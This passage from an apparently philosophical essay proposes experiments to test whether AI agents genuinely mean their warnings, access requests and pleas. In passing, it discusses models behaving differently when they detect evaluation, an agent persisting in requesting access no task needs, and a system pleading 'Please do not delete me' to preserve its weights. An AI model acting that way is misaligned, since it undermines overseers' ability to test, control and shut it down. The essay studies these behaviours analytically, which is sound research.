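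The factor of six is invented, and a real one would be hard to obtain. Researchers could estimate it roughly by building agents whose aims they know, as in the experiment with the hidden goal. They could reward one agent whenever a reader ends up with a correct view of the script, train another only to copy old warnings, and measure how much more often the first one passes. Anyone who thinks reward cannot produce an intention will reject this calibration, because on that view neither agent means anything.

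Everything so far concerns an aim to inform, but Grice also required an overt intention, one that the speaker means the hearer to recognise. One could test for this with a case in which it would make a difference to behaviour. Suppose the engineer cancels the migration because it's time for lunch, but mistakes the agent's warning for a suggested comment and writes back, "I've put your comment at the top of the script." An agent that wanted only to save the table has no reason to write again. One that also wanted her to recognise its message as a warning has some reason to answer, "That wasn't a comment. I was telling you not to run it." An agent might keep quiet out of politeness, or correct her because it corrects everything, so this test would need its own controls.

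Several results would count against an intention to warn her. The agent's messages might vary with the script but never with what she knows. It might keep repeating the warning after she has deleted the script, or send the same warning to a colleague who has no access to the database. Internal evidence could count against the intention even more strongly, for example if changing the model's representation of its reader never affected the message, while removing one alarming word from the script always did.

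All such tests are valid only if the agent behaves as it would at work. Research suggests that language models can often detect when they are being evaluated, so an experimenter should hide the test among ordinary tasks. An agent that warned carefully only when it seemed to be observed would spoil the experiment, although that behavior would itself be an interesting kind of audience sensitivity.

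### Why the access request needs a different test

The test of the warning depends on what the engineer knows, but that would be a poor way to test the access request. She may know that the agent wants to read the log folder and still not have granted access, so asking her again would not be odd. A request should depend instead on whether the agent still lacks what it asked for.

The experiments with food are a better model here. *Individual variation in animal communication* describes how orangutans repeated their signals when somebody had partly understood them and used different signals when nobody had understood. Similarly, the engineer could respond to "Please give me read access to the log folder" in several ways:

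- She opens the whole folder. The agent should stop asking.
- She opens one file in it. The agent should ask for the rest, probably in much the same words.
- She opens the wrong folder. The agent should change its words, for instance by giving the full path.
- She does nothing, but the user pastes the logs into the conversation. The agent should stop asking, although nobody has granted the request.

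The last response is the most informative, because an agent that asked in order to read the logs no longer needs an answer, while one that is following the pattern of a conversation is likely to wait for one. An agent that has been told to keep asking until it gets permission would fail this test. Its request would still count as a real request from the company or the user, but it would be weak evidence that the agent had an aim of its own.

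One could also have the user cancel the task. If the agent then withdraws its request, the request depended on the task, which fits the view that the agent was asking on the user's behalf. If it keeps asking for a folder that no task requires, it may have an aim that nobody gave it, which would also be a security concern.

The plea against deletion involves neither a danger to the reader nor a task to finish, so an experimenter has less to vary. She could vary who receives it and see whether the system also pleads with people who cannot prevent the deletion. She could also reply that she will keep the weights and only close this conversation. A system that wanted its weights to survive should then stop pleading, and one that cared about the conversation should ask her to save that instead. Either response would be some evidence that "me" referred to something and that the plea had a purpose.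 If the system repeats "Please do not delete me" whatever she promises, she has little reason to think that it was asking for anything.
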